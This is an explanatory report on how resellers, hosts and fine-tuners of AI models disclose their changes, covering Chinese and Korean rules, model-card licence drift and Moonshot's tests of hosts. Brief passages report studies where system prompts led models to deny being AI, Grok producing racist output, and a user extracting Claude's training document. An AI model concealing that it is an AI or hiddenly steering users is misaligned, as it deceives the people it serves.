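For language models and similar services, the authorities have since split the process into filing and registration. The Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* describes both. Filing covers the model service itself. The provincial internet regulator passes the application to the national one, which publishes the filing number. Registration covers a service that directly calls a model someone else has already filed, through an API (a connection between programs) or by other means. An integrator that buys access to a filed model therefore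 registers its app and relies on the developer's filing for the model.

Under an official Beijing notice, which the financial news service 智通財經 (2025) republished in December 2025, an app or function that is already live should disclose which filed service it uses, including the model's name and filing number. This information must appear in a prominent place or on the product's details page. Separate rules also require the app to label its output as AI-generated.

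Companies do use the registration route. By 30 June 2025, regulators had accepted 439 filings and 233 registrations, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports 48 new filings and 46 new registrations in January and February 2026. Beijing alone had 147 registered apps by then, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026).

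These figures count filings and do not show whether apps run the models they display. The intermediary supplies the model name both on the product page and in replies, although the filing number can be looked up in a public list. The notice does not require intermediaries to disclose changes such as a hidden prompt or quantised weights.

The best-documented enforcement came from an app store. 解 and 赵 report that on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services. Citing earlier rules on synthetic media, the store told the apps' makers that the apps lacked the permits needed to operate in China. The episode shows that a store can block unlicensed apps quickly, but not that anyone checks whether a displayed model name is true. In CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of China's national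 safety standard for generative AI, the translators also consider it unclear how enforceable the standard's stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace models so often.

### South Korea: developers and businesses that use AI

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026 (International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*). The Act, No. 21311 (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026), places its duties on two groups of "AI business operators".

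Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives examples of AI developers and AI-using businesses. An AI developer develops AI and provides it to others, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and the Korean company Naver does with HyperCLOVA. An AI-using business builds a product or service on a developer's AI, as Wrtn Technologies does with its writing service. Someone who only uses the output, such as a studio that makes a video with OpenAI's Sora, is a user and has no duties as an operator.

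Most integrators are AI-using businesses. A fine-tuner is harder to classify because it takes AI from a developer but may also develop and supply something new. The classification matters less for transparency than it would in the EU, because Article 31 applies to both developers and AI-using businesses. Operators must tell users in advance that a product relies on generative AI and indicate that its output came from AI, but they don't have to name the model or describe changes to it.

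Industry groups said the division was too blurred. CCIA (2025), which represents technology companies, argued that the Act and the draft decree used "AI business operator" too broadly and inconsistently. It wanted separate duties for developers and for companies that build AI into services, and a definition of "user" limited to the person who finally receives the product. BSA asked the ministry to delete Article 26(3) of the draft decree, which it said would confuse the two groups' responsibilities. The dispute matters to an integrator because the developer would owe it a notice if it counted as a user, whereas an operator owes notices to others.

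The ministry released revised guidelines on Article 31 on 27 January 2026, five days after the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* (2026). It has announced a grace period of at least a year on fines, so there is little enforcement to learn from. Further amendments took effect in July 2026, but the amendments described in Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) concern matters such as public purchasing and people with poor access to AI.

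### One altered image model under three laws

Suppose a developer publishes an image model's weights with a program that marks every picture the model generates. A hobbyist fine-tunes the model on fashion photographs, removes the marking program and uploads the new version to a download site. A company builds a clothing app on the new version, runs the model on its own servers and, in January 2027, offers the app to the public in California, China and South Korea. The table shows who probably has to do what.

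| | California | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| App company | Mark its images and offer a tool that reads the marks | Label its images, file or register, and display the model's name and number | Tell users that the app uses AI, and label its images |
| Hobbyist | Mark the output, and repair or withdraw the model after a notice | Nothing, if the hobbyist offers no service to the public | Unclear, since a hobbyist may not be a business |
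| Download site | Not knowingly offer the altered model | Nothing under the filing rules | Nothing, unless it also supplies AI as a business |
| Original developer | Act within 72 hours of learning that an identifiable licensee removed the marking | Nothing about the altered copy | Nothing about the altered copy |

All three laws hold the app company responsible for marking, even though someone else removed the marking. In California, the company would struggle to argue that marking is technically infeasible, because it can add the record to each picture after the model produces it. If it ran the app for 30 days without doing so, the daily penalties would total $150,000.

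In China, registration is for apps that directly call a filed model. A fine-tuned copy on the company's own servers is a different model, so it probably needs its own filing. If the company registered anyway and displayed the original model's name and filing number, users would see an official-looking entry for a model that the hobbyist had since altered. If nobody had filed the original model in China, the company would have no number to display.

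In South Korea the company can comply without knowing where its model came from. It has to say that the app uses AI and that AI made the pictures, and both statements are true whether or not the model has been altered.

The company may not know that anyone removed the marking, because these laws don't require the hobbyist to mention it on the model's page. The company can check before launch by generating a few pictures and running them through the original developer's verification tool, which California requires to be free and usable by other software. If the tool finds no record, the marking is missing or the tool cannot read it, and the company should add its own.

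## Writing a notice of changes

The clothing company in the last example had to discover the missing marking by testing, because nobody had written it down. It could have learned this from a notice of changes, in which an intermediary states what it altered, in which version, and with what known effect. No law or contract described so far prescribes a complete form for such a notice. The GSA clause comes closest, but its seven-day reports cover only harmful changes during a federal contract, so other intermediaries have to design the notice themselves.

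### What to put in it

A notice should first identify the developer, the model, the exact release and the endpoint that serves it, because a product name can mislead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), the published system prompt for the company's own apps, states that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share one underlying model and that only Fable has certain extra safety measures. One model name can also cover more than one endpoint. OpenRouter lists two endpoints for DeepSeek R1 at a single host, one labelled "turbo".

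The host has to state the precision because customers can hardly find it out for themselves. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell 8-bit copies of four open-weight models from the originals, using 10,000 replies from each version. Accuracy stayed between 48 and 52 percent, no better than chance. When they asked the models themselves for technical details such as precision, fewer than 5 percent of the answers were right. Stating only the number of bits isn't quite enough. OpenRouter distinguishes two 4-bit formats, int4, which spaces its values evenly, and fp4, which packs them more closely around zero. It also warns that the loss of quality depends on the quantisation method.

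The notice should describe any fine-tuning or merging, and state "none" if there was none, because a reader can't tell what a blank means. It should also list default settings and limits, because a reseller can make answers worse without changing the weights, as may have happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash in the audit of shadow APIs.

For each added system prompt, the customer needs to know what instructions it contains and whether they can remove it. For each filter, the notice should specify not only the categories it covers but also whether it checks inputs, outputs or both, at what severity it blocks, which languages it has been tested in, and what the user sees when it acts. Even thorough documentation can be ambiguous about severity. Microsoft sets its default threshold at "medium" and says the service blocks content that "exceeds" the threshold, which could mean that medium content gets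 through. A customer's complaint, *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, suggests that it doesn't. The filter blocked a French instruction to ask users whether they prefer formal or informal address, and labelled it "Sexual (medium)".

A fallback rule should state what triggers it, which model is substituted, and how customers can recognise that model's replies. It also helps to state what share of recent traffic the substitute handled. The notice needs a date and a reference to the version it replaces.

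The known effects are the hardest part of the notice to write well. The intermediary should compare its service with the unaltered model, give the number and kind of test questions, report each change separately where it can, and list what it did not test. It should also name a contact who can reach whoever controls the altered part. Müller (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, complained that a safety filter was blocking transcripts of therapy sessions that licensed clinicians had to document. Support staff said they had forwarded the request for an exception, but Müller saw no change.

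### How much a hidden prompt can change

In *Position is Power* (2025), Neumann, Zafar and colleagues tested six commercial models from 2024, made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They told each model that its user belonged to one of 50 groups, such as Christians, socialists or people with a chronic illness. They put this information either in the system prompt or in the user's own message. The model then wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups.

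A sentiment classifier scored how negative each description was, from 0 to 1. For each described group, the researchers calculated the range between the highest and lowest scores across audiences, then averaged these ranges. For five of the six models, the average range was wider when the information about the audience came from the system prompt than when it came from the user, by 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.127 for GPT-4o. The sixth, GPT-4o mini, showed almost no difference. When the system prompt identified the user as a nationalist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who "lack the courage and conviction to take a firm stand". It described them neutrally, as people who judge each issue on its merits, when the user introduced themselves as a nationalist.

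The researchers also had the models rank four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, including organ transplants. The answers again depended on whether the information was in the system prompt or the user's message. When the system prompt identified the user as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked patient C ahead of patient B and imitated Black American speech. It did neither when the same fact was in the user's message.

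The paper attributes these differences to the position of the information, but its design doesn't isolate position. The system prompt also included an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", which was missing from the user's message. This extra wording may account for much of the effect. The cause hardly matters to someone writing a notice, because in either case two sentences that a user would normally never see changed the answer. The size of the effect in current models is unknown.

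Neumann and colleagues also point out that each organisation in a supply chain sees only the prompt it added. If a chatbot starts to show a bias, none of them can tell whose instruction caused it, or whether two instructions that were harmless on their own caused it together. An intermediary should therefore pass on the notices it receives from upstream along with its own.

A system prompt can also interfere with the simpler option of having the model itself tell users about its instructions. *RealityTest* (2026) measured how often models disclose that they are AI when asked. With a system prompt that gave them a role to play, they did so in 52 to 78 percent of cases. When the prompt also told them never to disclose it, the figure fell to between 3 and 27 percent. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) found that a longer description of the role, about 200 words, generally lowered the rate even though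 it didn't mention questions about identity. The effect of adding an instruction to always disclose varied with the company behind the model and the type of input. If models don't reliably disclose even that they are AI, the intermediary has to put its notice in the interface or the documentation, where no prompt can suppress it.

### What hosts, routers and developers disclose now

Microsoft documents its default filters for Azure OpenAI by category and model type. The four main text filters apply to both prompts and replies, and a separate check looks for protected text or code in replies. Microsoft publishes example sentences for each severity level and lists the eight languages in which it trained and tested the four main filters.

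Azure also reports what the filter did. If it blocks a prompt, the customer's program receives an error. If it cuts a reply, the field for the reason the reply ended is set to "content_filter", and Microsoft's *Content filter* warns that the remaining text may be incomplete. The sample response in Microsoft's *Content filter annotations* shows the severity found in each category and whether the filter acted on it. All this goes to the customer's program, so a tenant using the letting agency's chatbot would see it only if the agency chose to display it. The agency can also change the defaults, so the tenant can't tell from Microsoft's public page which settings apply.

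OpenRouter keeps a public record of each endpoint, with a precision field that can hold one of eight formats or "unknown" (*PublicEndpointQuantization*). It is less open about one of its routing rules. When a request includes tools, OpenRouter by default stops favouring cheap hosts and ranks all hosts by speed, by how reliably they complete tool calls, and by internal test results that it has not yet published. Customers can learn that the rule exists and switch it off, but they can't check the ranking.

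Among developers, Anthropic publishes dated system prompts for its apps, and xAI keeps those for its chatbot Grok in a public repository that records every edit. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, used that record to trace a week of changes in July 2025, when Grok was producing racist output. On 9 July xAI deleted a line encouraging well-substantiated but politically incorrect claims. On 12 July it added a line permitting them. On 15 July it told Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or xAI. Anyone who read only the final prompt would have missed most of these changes, so an intermediary should keep its old notices available.

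OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, a long document on how its models should behave. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, describes it as OpenAI's main publication on system instructions. The Model Spec sets out general rules, not the text of a particular prompt. None of these publications covers what a business customer adds.

Developers' rules let those customers hide much from users. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude should behave, allows a business to give Claude a persona or restrict what it discusses without explaining why. For example, an airline may forbid it to discuss the weather, presumably so passengers don't take its remarks as a forecast of delays. Claude should assume that users might not see these instructions. By default, it must still tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't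 say why, and it must not deceive them in ways that could cause real harm. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly separates a small set of rules that no customer can override from a larger set of defaults.

Under Anthropic's rules, the letting agency could probably instruct Claude to recommend the agency's own mediator without telling tenants about the instruction, in which case they would learn of it only from a notice. The rules forbid businesses from turning Claude against its users' basic interests, but steering people towards a paid service usually doesn't go that far.

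### Four readers with different needs

Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people about system prompts. Sixty-eight percent definitely wanted some transparency, 21 percent wanted it in certain situations, and 11 percent did not want it. When asked what form disclosure should take, 27 percent chose the complete prompt and 23 percent chose a summary. Summaries were more popular at the start of a chat, and full prompts in the settings menu. The most popular times for disclosure were at first use (60 percent) and after an update (55 percent).

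These are stated wishes, and people often ask for information they never open. Survey participants had also just seen examples of real prompts, which probably raised their interest, and 44 percent of them used AI every day. The best evidence that people seek out prompts on their own is the popularity of leaked ones. By July 2025, about 65,900 GitHub users, most of them probably programmers, had bookmarked the most popular collection. It is sensible to assume that most users will read a few lines at most, and to keep the details one click away for the rest.

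| Reader | What they have to decide | What they need | Where to put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| End user | Whether to trust an answer or ask elsewhere | Subjects the assistant avoids, products it favours, when a weaker model answers, where to report a fault | A few lines in the chat window |
| Business customer | Whether to buy, and how to configure the service | Every item, with test results and warning of changes | Documentation and contract |
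| Developer | Whether a reported fault is its own | Exact release, precision, changes to weights and safety behaviour | A public page, quoted in fault reports |
| Regulator | Whether the notice was true on a given date | All past versions, full prompts, raw test results, fallback records | On request, in confidence |

The business customer is also the intermediary closest to the end user, so it has to pick out the few facts that affect users and add a description of its own changes. The developer is easy to forget because it usually has no contract with a reseller of open weights. But users who get poor answers from a damaged copy will tend to blame the developer, whose name is on the model.

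### When to publish the full prompt

An intermediary should publish the exact words of any instruction that favours its own products, takes a side on a disputed question, or limits advice on law, health or money. A summary can easily soften such instructions, for example by turning "Refer disputes to our own mediator" into "help users resolve disputes". Federal purchasing policy already treats visibility as a partial remedy. The neutrality principle that Vought quotes bars developers from building partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

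A summary is enough for instructions about tone, layout or the use of tools. The nine Anthropic system prompts that Neumann and colleagues collected averaged 11,714 characters, and an ordinary user would struggle to find the few sentences that matter in a text that long. The summary should still list every forbidden subject and any persona.

Companies have two main reasons for secrecy. The first is that a good prompt takes work to write and a competitor could copy it. Leaks weaken this argument. Neumann and colleagues assembled 1,309 prompts, all but 32 from public community collections, and many of those came from closed products. Text that was never in a prompt can leak too. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, describes how a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values that Anthropic had used in training. Anthropic confirmed that the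 document was real and later published the full constitution.

Leaks are no substitute for disclosure, though. A leaked prompt may be incomplete, out of date or partly invented by the model. Customers have no way to check, so they can't rely on it, even though a determined competitor can probably get a usable copy.

The other reason is that safeguards are easier to evade when people know how they work. This is a serious concern for filters, and the argument from leaks doesn't apply to them. The model normally has no access to a filter's word lists or scores, so it can't reveal them, and publishing them would give attackers new information. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its public prompt. When Claude declines a request for child-safety reasons, it should state the principle but not which cues it noticed or where the limit lies.

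An intermediary can do the same by publishing the filter's categories, severity levels and error rates while withholding word lists and exact scores. Attackers can still find the limits by trial and error, and including the category and severity in a response makes that easier. Azure returns both anyway, and without them an honest customer would struggle to work out why a request had failed. In the survey, 73 percent of participants accepted security as a valid argument against publishing prompts, yet most still wanted transparency.

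If a prompt is long and valuable, an intermediary can publish a summary and give the full text to business customers and regulators in confidence. This works only if the recipients are allowed to compare the two and object when the summary leaves something out.

### A complete notice

The following notice is for a fictional reseller, Northgate. Northgate sells access to Heron 70B, a fictional open-weight model hosted by another company, Castle. Northgate and Castle have added a safety prompt, an output filter and a fallback for busy periods.

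| Item | Notice of changes, version 4 |
|---|---|
| Date | In force from 1 December 2026. Replaces version 3 of 14 September 2026, which covered an 8-bit copy |
| Base model | Heron 70B Instruct, release 2.1, from Heron Labs, at the endpoint "heron-70b" |
| Precision | 4-bit (int4). Castle converted the developer's 16-bit weights with the GPTQ method |
| Other changes to the weights | None |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7 unless the customer sets another. Replies stop at 4,000 tokens |
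| System prompt | Northgate puts this before the customer's own prompt, and customers cannot remove it: "Do not explain how to make weapons or illegal drugs. If someone may be at risk of suicide, give a crisis line first. When you decline, name the subject you cannot help with." |
| Output filter | Castle's filter checks replies, but not users' messages, for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. It blocks medium and high severity. The user sees "The filter blocked this reply", and the customer's program receives the category. Customers can choose to block only high severity |
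| Fallback | If a request waits more than 10 seconds, Heron 8B Instruct, release 2.1, answers at 16 bits with the same prompt and filter. The model field in the reply names it. It answered 3 percent of requests in November. Customers can switch it off and receive an error instead |
| Effect on accuracy | Correct answers to 2,000 customer-service questions, 24 to 26 November: original 16-bit model 86.2 percent, 4-bit copy alone 83.0, 4-bit copy with prompt and filter 82.4, fallback with prompt and filter 67.6 |
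| Effect on safety | Of 200 requests for forbidden content, the original model answered 46 and this service answered 9. The filter wrongly blocked 14 of 1,000 harmless replies, most of them about medicines |
| Not tested | Languages other than English, and conversations longer than 20 turns |
| Faults | Service desk, 020 7946 0123, weekdays 9 to 5. Quote the request number. Northgate passes filter faults to Castle within one working day |

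Because Northgate tested the changes separately, a customer can see where the losses come from. Quantisation lowered the score by 3.2 percentage points. With 2,000 questions, chance could move that difference by about two points in either direction, so the loss is probably real. The prompt and filter lowered the score by a further 0.6 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

The fallback hardly affects average accuracy, which is 0.97 × 82.4 + 0.03 × 67.6 = 82.0 percent. But a user who reaches the smaller model gets about 32 wrong answers in 100 instead of 18, and this happens when the service is busiest. A letting agency that answers questions about deposits might well switch the fallback off and let people wait.

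If the agency keeps it, the notice to tenants could read: "This assistant runs on a compressed copy of Heron 70B. At busy times a smaller model answers. It makes more mistakes, and we label its replies. We have told the assistant to suggest our own mediation service, but you can use another. To report a wrong answer, call the office." The agency supplies the sentence about mediation because Northgate doesn't know what its customers put in their prompts.

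### The same notice made vague

Northgate could instead have published this:

> We offer Heron 70B with industry-standard optimisations for speed. We apply appropriate safeguards to protect users, and we may use alternative models to keep the service reliable. Performance may vary. Please contact support with any questions.

Every sentence in the notice is true, but the wording is vague. "Industry-standard optimisations" refers to the 4-bit weights, which make the model less accurate. "Appropriate safeguards" refers to a prompt that customers cannot remove and a filter that sometimes blocks harmless answers about medicines, which a pharmacy would want to know before buying. A reader could take "alternative models" to mean equally good ones, but the substitute gets nearly twice as many answers wrong. The notice also omits that customers can switch off the substitution and that the model field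 would reveal it.

The vague notice also protects Northgate because no test could show that "industry-standard optimisations" is false. A customer with the published weights could check a specific claim, such as that the model is release 2.1 running at int4. Northgate also wouldn't have to update the vague notice if Castle moved from 8-bit to 4-bit weights, or if the fallback's share of requests grew from 3 percent to 30 percent.

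## Keeping a record of changes attached to open weights

Northgate can publish its notice on its own website because its customers have to get the model from Northgate. But anyone can download open weights, change them and upload the result under a new name, and the next user may never see the original page. A record of changes stays with the weights only if everyone who shares a copy includes it.

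### From release to paid endpoint

Much of this copying happens on Hugging Face, where each model has a repository, a folder of files with a public history of edits. The folder holds the weights and usually a model card. The card begins with a few lines of metadata, where the uploader can enter the licence and the "base model", meaning the model they started from.

The table follows Heron 70B, the fictional model in Northgate's notice, as it passes through four more parties. Heron Labs released it under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows almost any reuse as long as people keep certain notices.

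| Step | Parent named | Licence record | What disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron Labs releases the model | None, since it is the original | Apache label, full licence text, copyright notice | Nothing |
| A volunteer makes a 4-bit copy | Heron 70B | Apache label only | Licence text, copyright notice, most of the model card |
| A fine-tuner trains the copy on housing law | The 4-bit copy | None | The licence label and Heron Labs' test results |
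| A hobbyist merges it with a chattier model | One parent of two | MIT label | The second parent and the Apache terms |
| A host sells access to the merged model | None | The host's own terms | The last link back to Heron Labs |

The hobbyist saved the merged weights at 16 bits, so the host can truthfully advertise 16-bit precision. But some of the weights had passed through a 4-bit copy, and saving them at 16 bits does not restore the precision lost in rounding. The letting agency could learn this only from a record kept from the second step onwards.

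The chain is invented, but studies of real repositories have found most of these losses on a large scale. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 4,077 models labelled with one of three permissive licences. The licence text was missing from 95.8 percent of the repositories, and only 3.2 percent had both the text and a copyright notice. Repositories that only linked to the licence were counted as lacking the text, so some of these uploaders were less careless than the figure suggests. But all these models were used in published software, and obscure models probably lack these documents more often. Of the applications built on models that had both documents, only 5.75 percent kept the notice.

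Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models and found that a parent model's card is on average about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it. About 30 percent of the derived models' cards contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". Such phrases appear on the cards of fine-tuned models but not on those of merged or quantised ones, probably because fine-tuning software writes the card.

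Laufer and colleagues also compared licence labels across 320,065 links between parent models and their derivatives. The label changed in about 48,000 of them (14.98 percent). If each link had that same chance of a change, independently of the others, 39 percent of three-link chains would change licence at least once. The changes mostly ran from restrictive licences to looser ones. For example, the licence for Google's Gemma models forbids sexual chatbots and requires distributors to pass on a copy of its terms. Derivatives that dropped this licence adopted Apache 2.0 or MIT most often, and neither contains those rules. According to *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026), half of the models made directly from Gemma have no licence metadata at all.

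Releasing a modified model under a different licence does not always breach the original licence. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, fine-tuned its Music 3 model from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which is under Apache 2.0, and released the result under its own stricter licence. The licence file still mentions Qwen3-8B and its Apache terms. Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing* warns that customers commonly misread this to mean that Music 3 itself is under Apache 2.0. Even a properly kept record can therefore mislead if it doesn't make clear which terms apply to which model.

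### How often the parent is named

It is hard to tell how often makers of derivative models name the parent model. A model with no base model in its metadata may be an original or a derivative whose maker left the field blank. Laufer and colleagues' licence comparison covers only declared links, so it misses undeclared derivatives, whose makers may well follow the parent's licence less often.

Studies of metadata quality count many kinds of fault together, so they don't show how many models have a concealed parent. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* found a licence risk or conflict in 55.46 percent of the models it analysed, mostly because of poor metadata in the model's own repository. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96 percent had at least one critical metadata field missing or wrong.

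IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 declared descendants over five generations when Laufer and colleagues collected their data. Of its 18 direct derivatives, 13 were quantised copies, and only two of the 18 had derivatives of their own. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that only 7 percent of downloads go to models two or more derivations away from an original, so a rule that made people record just the first change would cover most downloads, though not the letting agency's model.

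The record can also become incomplete when another company hosts the model. *Kimi-K2.6* (2026), NVIDIA's page for its hosted copy of Moonshot's model, puts the service under NVIDIA's own agreement but links to Moonshot's licence, the original repository and third-party notices. The numerical precision a host uses is often harder to find. *MiniMax-M3 API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, from Artificial Analysis, lists nine companies serving MiniMax-M3 and gives the number format for four of them.

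### What the licences require

Apache 2.0 comes closest to a general duty to disclose changes. Section 4(b) requires anyone who distributes modified files to make them carry "prominent notices stating that You changed the files". The notice doesn't have to say what the change was, so the volunteer could comply with one line. Because a weights file isn't readable text, the sensible place for that line is an accompanying text file or the model card. The condition applies only to people who distribute copies, so a host that keeps the weights on its own computers and sends out only replies doesn't have to give notice.

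Meta's licences for its Llama models do cover hosts. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) requires anyone who offers the model, a derivative or a service containing either to supply a copy of the licence and "prominently display 'Built with Llama'". Distributed copies must include a "Notice" file with Meta's copyright line. Anyone who uses Llama to create or improve another model that they release must "include 'Llama' at the beginning of any such AI model name". Meta set the same naming rule for Llama 3.2. If Heron were a Llama model, the fine-tuner could not call the result TenantLaw 70B but could call it Llama TenantLaw 70B. The naming rule also covers models trained only on Llama's replies, so a model with Llama in its name may not contain any of Llama's weights.

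Newer Chinese licences tie notices to commercial size. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) for Kimi K2 requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to "prominently display 'Kimi K2' on the user interface". The licence for Kimi K2.5, which Willison (2026) quotes, has the same clause with the newer name. Maffulli (2025) asked on an open-source mailing list, in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, whether this was badgeware, meaning software that people may use only if they display its maker's brand.

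MiniMax's licence for its M3 model requires every commercial user, whatever its size, to display "Built with MiniMax M3" on a website, product screen or similar place, and expressly applies this to fine-tuned versions. Companies whose M3 products earn up to $20 million a year must also email MiniMax once, and those earning more need written permission. MiniMax can therefore find out who is using its model, but the email need not describe any changes to it.

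The terms in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* repository are stricter for hosts. A company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it sells access to language models and its corporate group takes in more than $20 million in any 12 months. Merely relaying requests to another company's host doesn't count as selling access, so most routers don't need an agreement. Moonshot could use these agreements to require large hosts to pass tests or report their changes.

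K3's terms are weaker on public disclosure. The duty to display "Kimi K3" does not apply to anyone who gets the model through Moonshot's "certified inference partners", so an integrator with 200 million users could buy K3 from such a partner and use it in a product without disclosing it.

A tenant could not learn from any of these terms that someone had quantised the model or trained it on housing law. The terms protect the developer's credit and income, and the public learns at most the name of an earlier model. Licences can also change after release. MiniMax first labelled its M2 model "mit" and later changed the label to "modified-mit", an edit listed in the repository's history as *Update LICENSE*. A derivative's record should therefore identify the exact version of the parent's repository that its maker copied, along with the date.

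### Who can enforce a notice

Whoever holds the rights in a model, usually its developer, can enforce its licence. Users who were not told about a change normally have no claim under the licence because they are not parties to it. If a licensee breaches Meta's terms, Meta can end the licence, and the licensee must then delete the model. Disputes under those terms go to the courts of California.

American courts have enforced notice conditions in free software licences. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a developer of model-railway software could claim copyright infringement against a company that reused his files without the credits and description of changes that his licence required. Jewitt and colleagues consider the law fairly settled for applications that include a model, because the model then works like any other software component. A defendant could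 still argue that copyright does not protect weights at all, because a training program, not a person, produces them.

Few uploaders seem worried about legal action. Laufer and colleagues take the drift towards looser licences as a sign that uploaders want openness more than they fear being sued. A developer would also gain little from suing a hobbyist, and it can't sue over a derivative it doesn't know about.

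### Composer 2 and Composer 2.5

The dispute over Cursor's Composer 2 shows that a developer may accept not being credited for its model. After outsiders found that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have named Kimi from the start, according to eWeek. Moonshot did not complain and described the use as part of an authorised commercial partnership through the host Fireworks AI. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) likewise reported that Cursor's commercial licence ran through Fireworks.

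Whether Cursor should have displayed "Kimi K2.5" in its program depends on the product's revenue and on what the companies agreed through Fireworks. In May, Digital Applied (2026), a marketing company's blog, still described the question as publicly unresolved. Moonshot, the party that could have enforced the clause, had approved the arrangement. Cursor's customers had a stronger interest in knowing which model the product used, but the licence gave them no way to require disclosure.

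With the next version, Cursor named the starting weights at launch. Its post of 18 May, as Digital Applied quotes it, says in one sentence that Composer 2.5 uses the same weights as Composer 2, "Moonshot's Kimi K2.5". *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* could then explain the further training step by step, drawing on Cursor's technical report. Customers deciding whether to adopt 2.5 had this information on the first day, whereas the first buyers of Composer 2 had to rely on someone inspecting network traffic.

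### How Moonshot tests other companies' copies

A developer of open weights can't see inside a host's computers, but its own service is the best reference for testing the host. Moonshot AI began testing hosts after users complained that its model Kimi K2 handled tools badly on some of them. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests that offer the model tools, then compares the replies with those from Moonshot's endpoint.

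The first measure, called F1, shows how far a host and Moonshot agree on when to call a tool:

F1 = 2 × requests where both call a tool ÷ (host's calls + Moonshot's calls).

In November 2025, Moonshot's endpoint called a tool in 1,274 of the 4,000 requests for the September version of K2. The copy hosted by Nebius called one in 644. Nebius's published score of 50.6 percent implies that both called a tool in about 485 requests, since 2 × 485 ÷ (644 + 1,274) is 50.6 percent. Nebius's copy therefore failed to call a tool in about 790 requests where Moonshot's did.

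Even a perfect copy would not score 100 percent, because the model draws its words at random. Moonshot repeatedly tested its own endpoint, which averaged 84 percent and never scored below 82.71, so Moonshot accepts any score above 80. For K2 Thinking, a version that reasons at length before answering, the threshold is 73.

The second measure is the share of a host's tool calls that follow the required format. A call that doesn't will usually fail in the customer's program. The table gives some of the results from 15 November 2025.

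| Model | Host | F1 | Valid tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2, September version | Fireworks | 80% or more | 100% |
| K2, September version | DeepInfra | 80% or more | 100% |
| K2, September version | Together | 80% or more | 71.96% |
| K2, September version | Groq | 69.52% | 100% |
| K2, September version | Nebius | 50.60% | 84.47% |
| K2 Thinking | Fireworks | 73% or more | 100% |
| K2 Thinking | DeepInfra | 73% or more | 86.91% |
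| K2 Thinking | Chutes | 68.10% | 83.05% |

On the same day, all of DeepInfra's calls were valid with one model, but about one in eight failed with the other. A host's score therefore applies to a single endpoint and is a poor guide to the company. Moonshot also reached many of the hosts through OpenRouter, so the router could have caused some of their faults.

The test covers only tool calls, so it would not reveal a hidden instruction to recommend a mediator. A host could also tune its service to the half of the requests that Moonshot has published, though publishing them lets customers run the test themselves. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a version of the test in an independent testing toolkit, compares a host's replies with stored replies from Moonshot.

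### What was wrong, and how hosts responded

Much of the trouble came from the software around the weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran K2 on vLLM, a free program for serving models, and got 218 valid tool calls where Moonshot's endpoint produced almost 1,300. The main fault was in the template, a small file that arranges a conversation into the format the model was trained on. Because of how Moonshot had written its template code, vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model tended to continue the user's text instead of replying. Another formatting error garbled earlier tool calls, and vLLM also discarded some good calls because their labels were slightly off.

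After Moonshot corrected its files on Hugging Face, the number of valid calls rose more than fourfold, though the weights and the model's name stayed the same. A host that truthfully advertised unmodified K2 weights might therefore have been serving a badly broken model or a mostly working one, depending on when it downloaded the template. vLLM now specifies which version of the repository users need, and a record of changes should also include that version.

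Nearly a quarter of the calls were still invalid after the repair, often because the model tried to use tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's own service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which limits the model to the tools on offer. vLLM had no equivalent at the time. Moonshot's service also renames tool labels from earlier in the conversation before the model sees them. The hosts in Moonshot's table were therefore being compared with the weights plus extra software. A developer that publishes such comparisons ought to give its own notice of changes, listing what its endpoint adds to the released files.

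Most public information about the hosts' reactions comes from OpenRouter, which treats them as long-term partners and so has a reason to describe them favorably. Clark (2025) wrote in *Provider Variance* that OpenRouter did not believe any of its hosts had ever deliberately lowered a model's quality, and that the hosts responded well to reports of faults. OpenRouter planned to show hosts their results privately, remove those outside an acceptable range and readmit them once they had fixed the problems. It also offered customers endpoints limited to the hosts that handled tools best.

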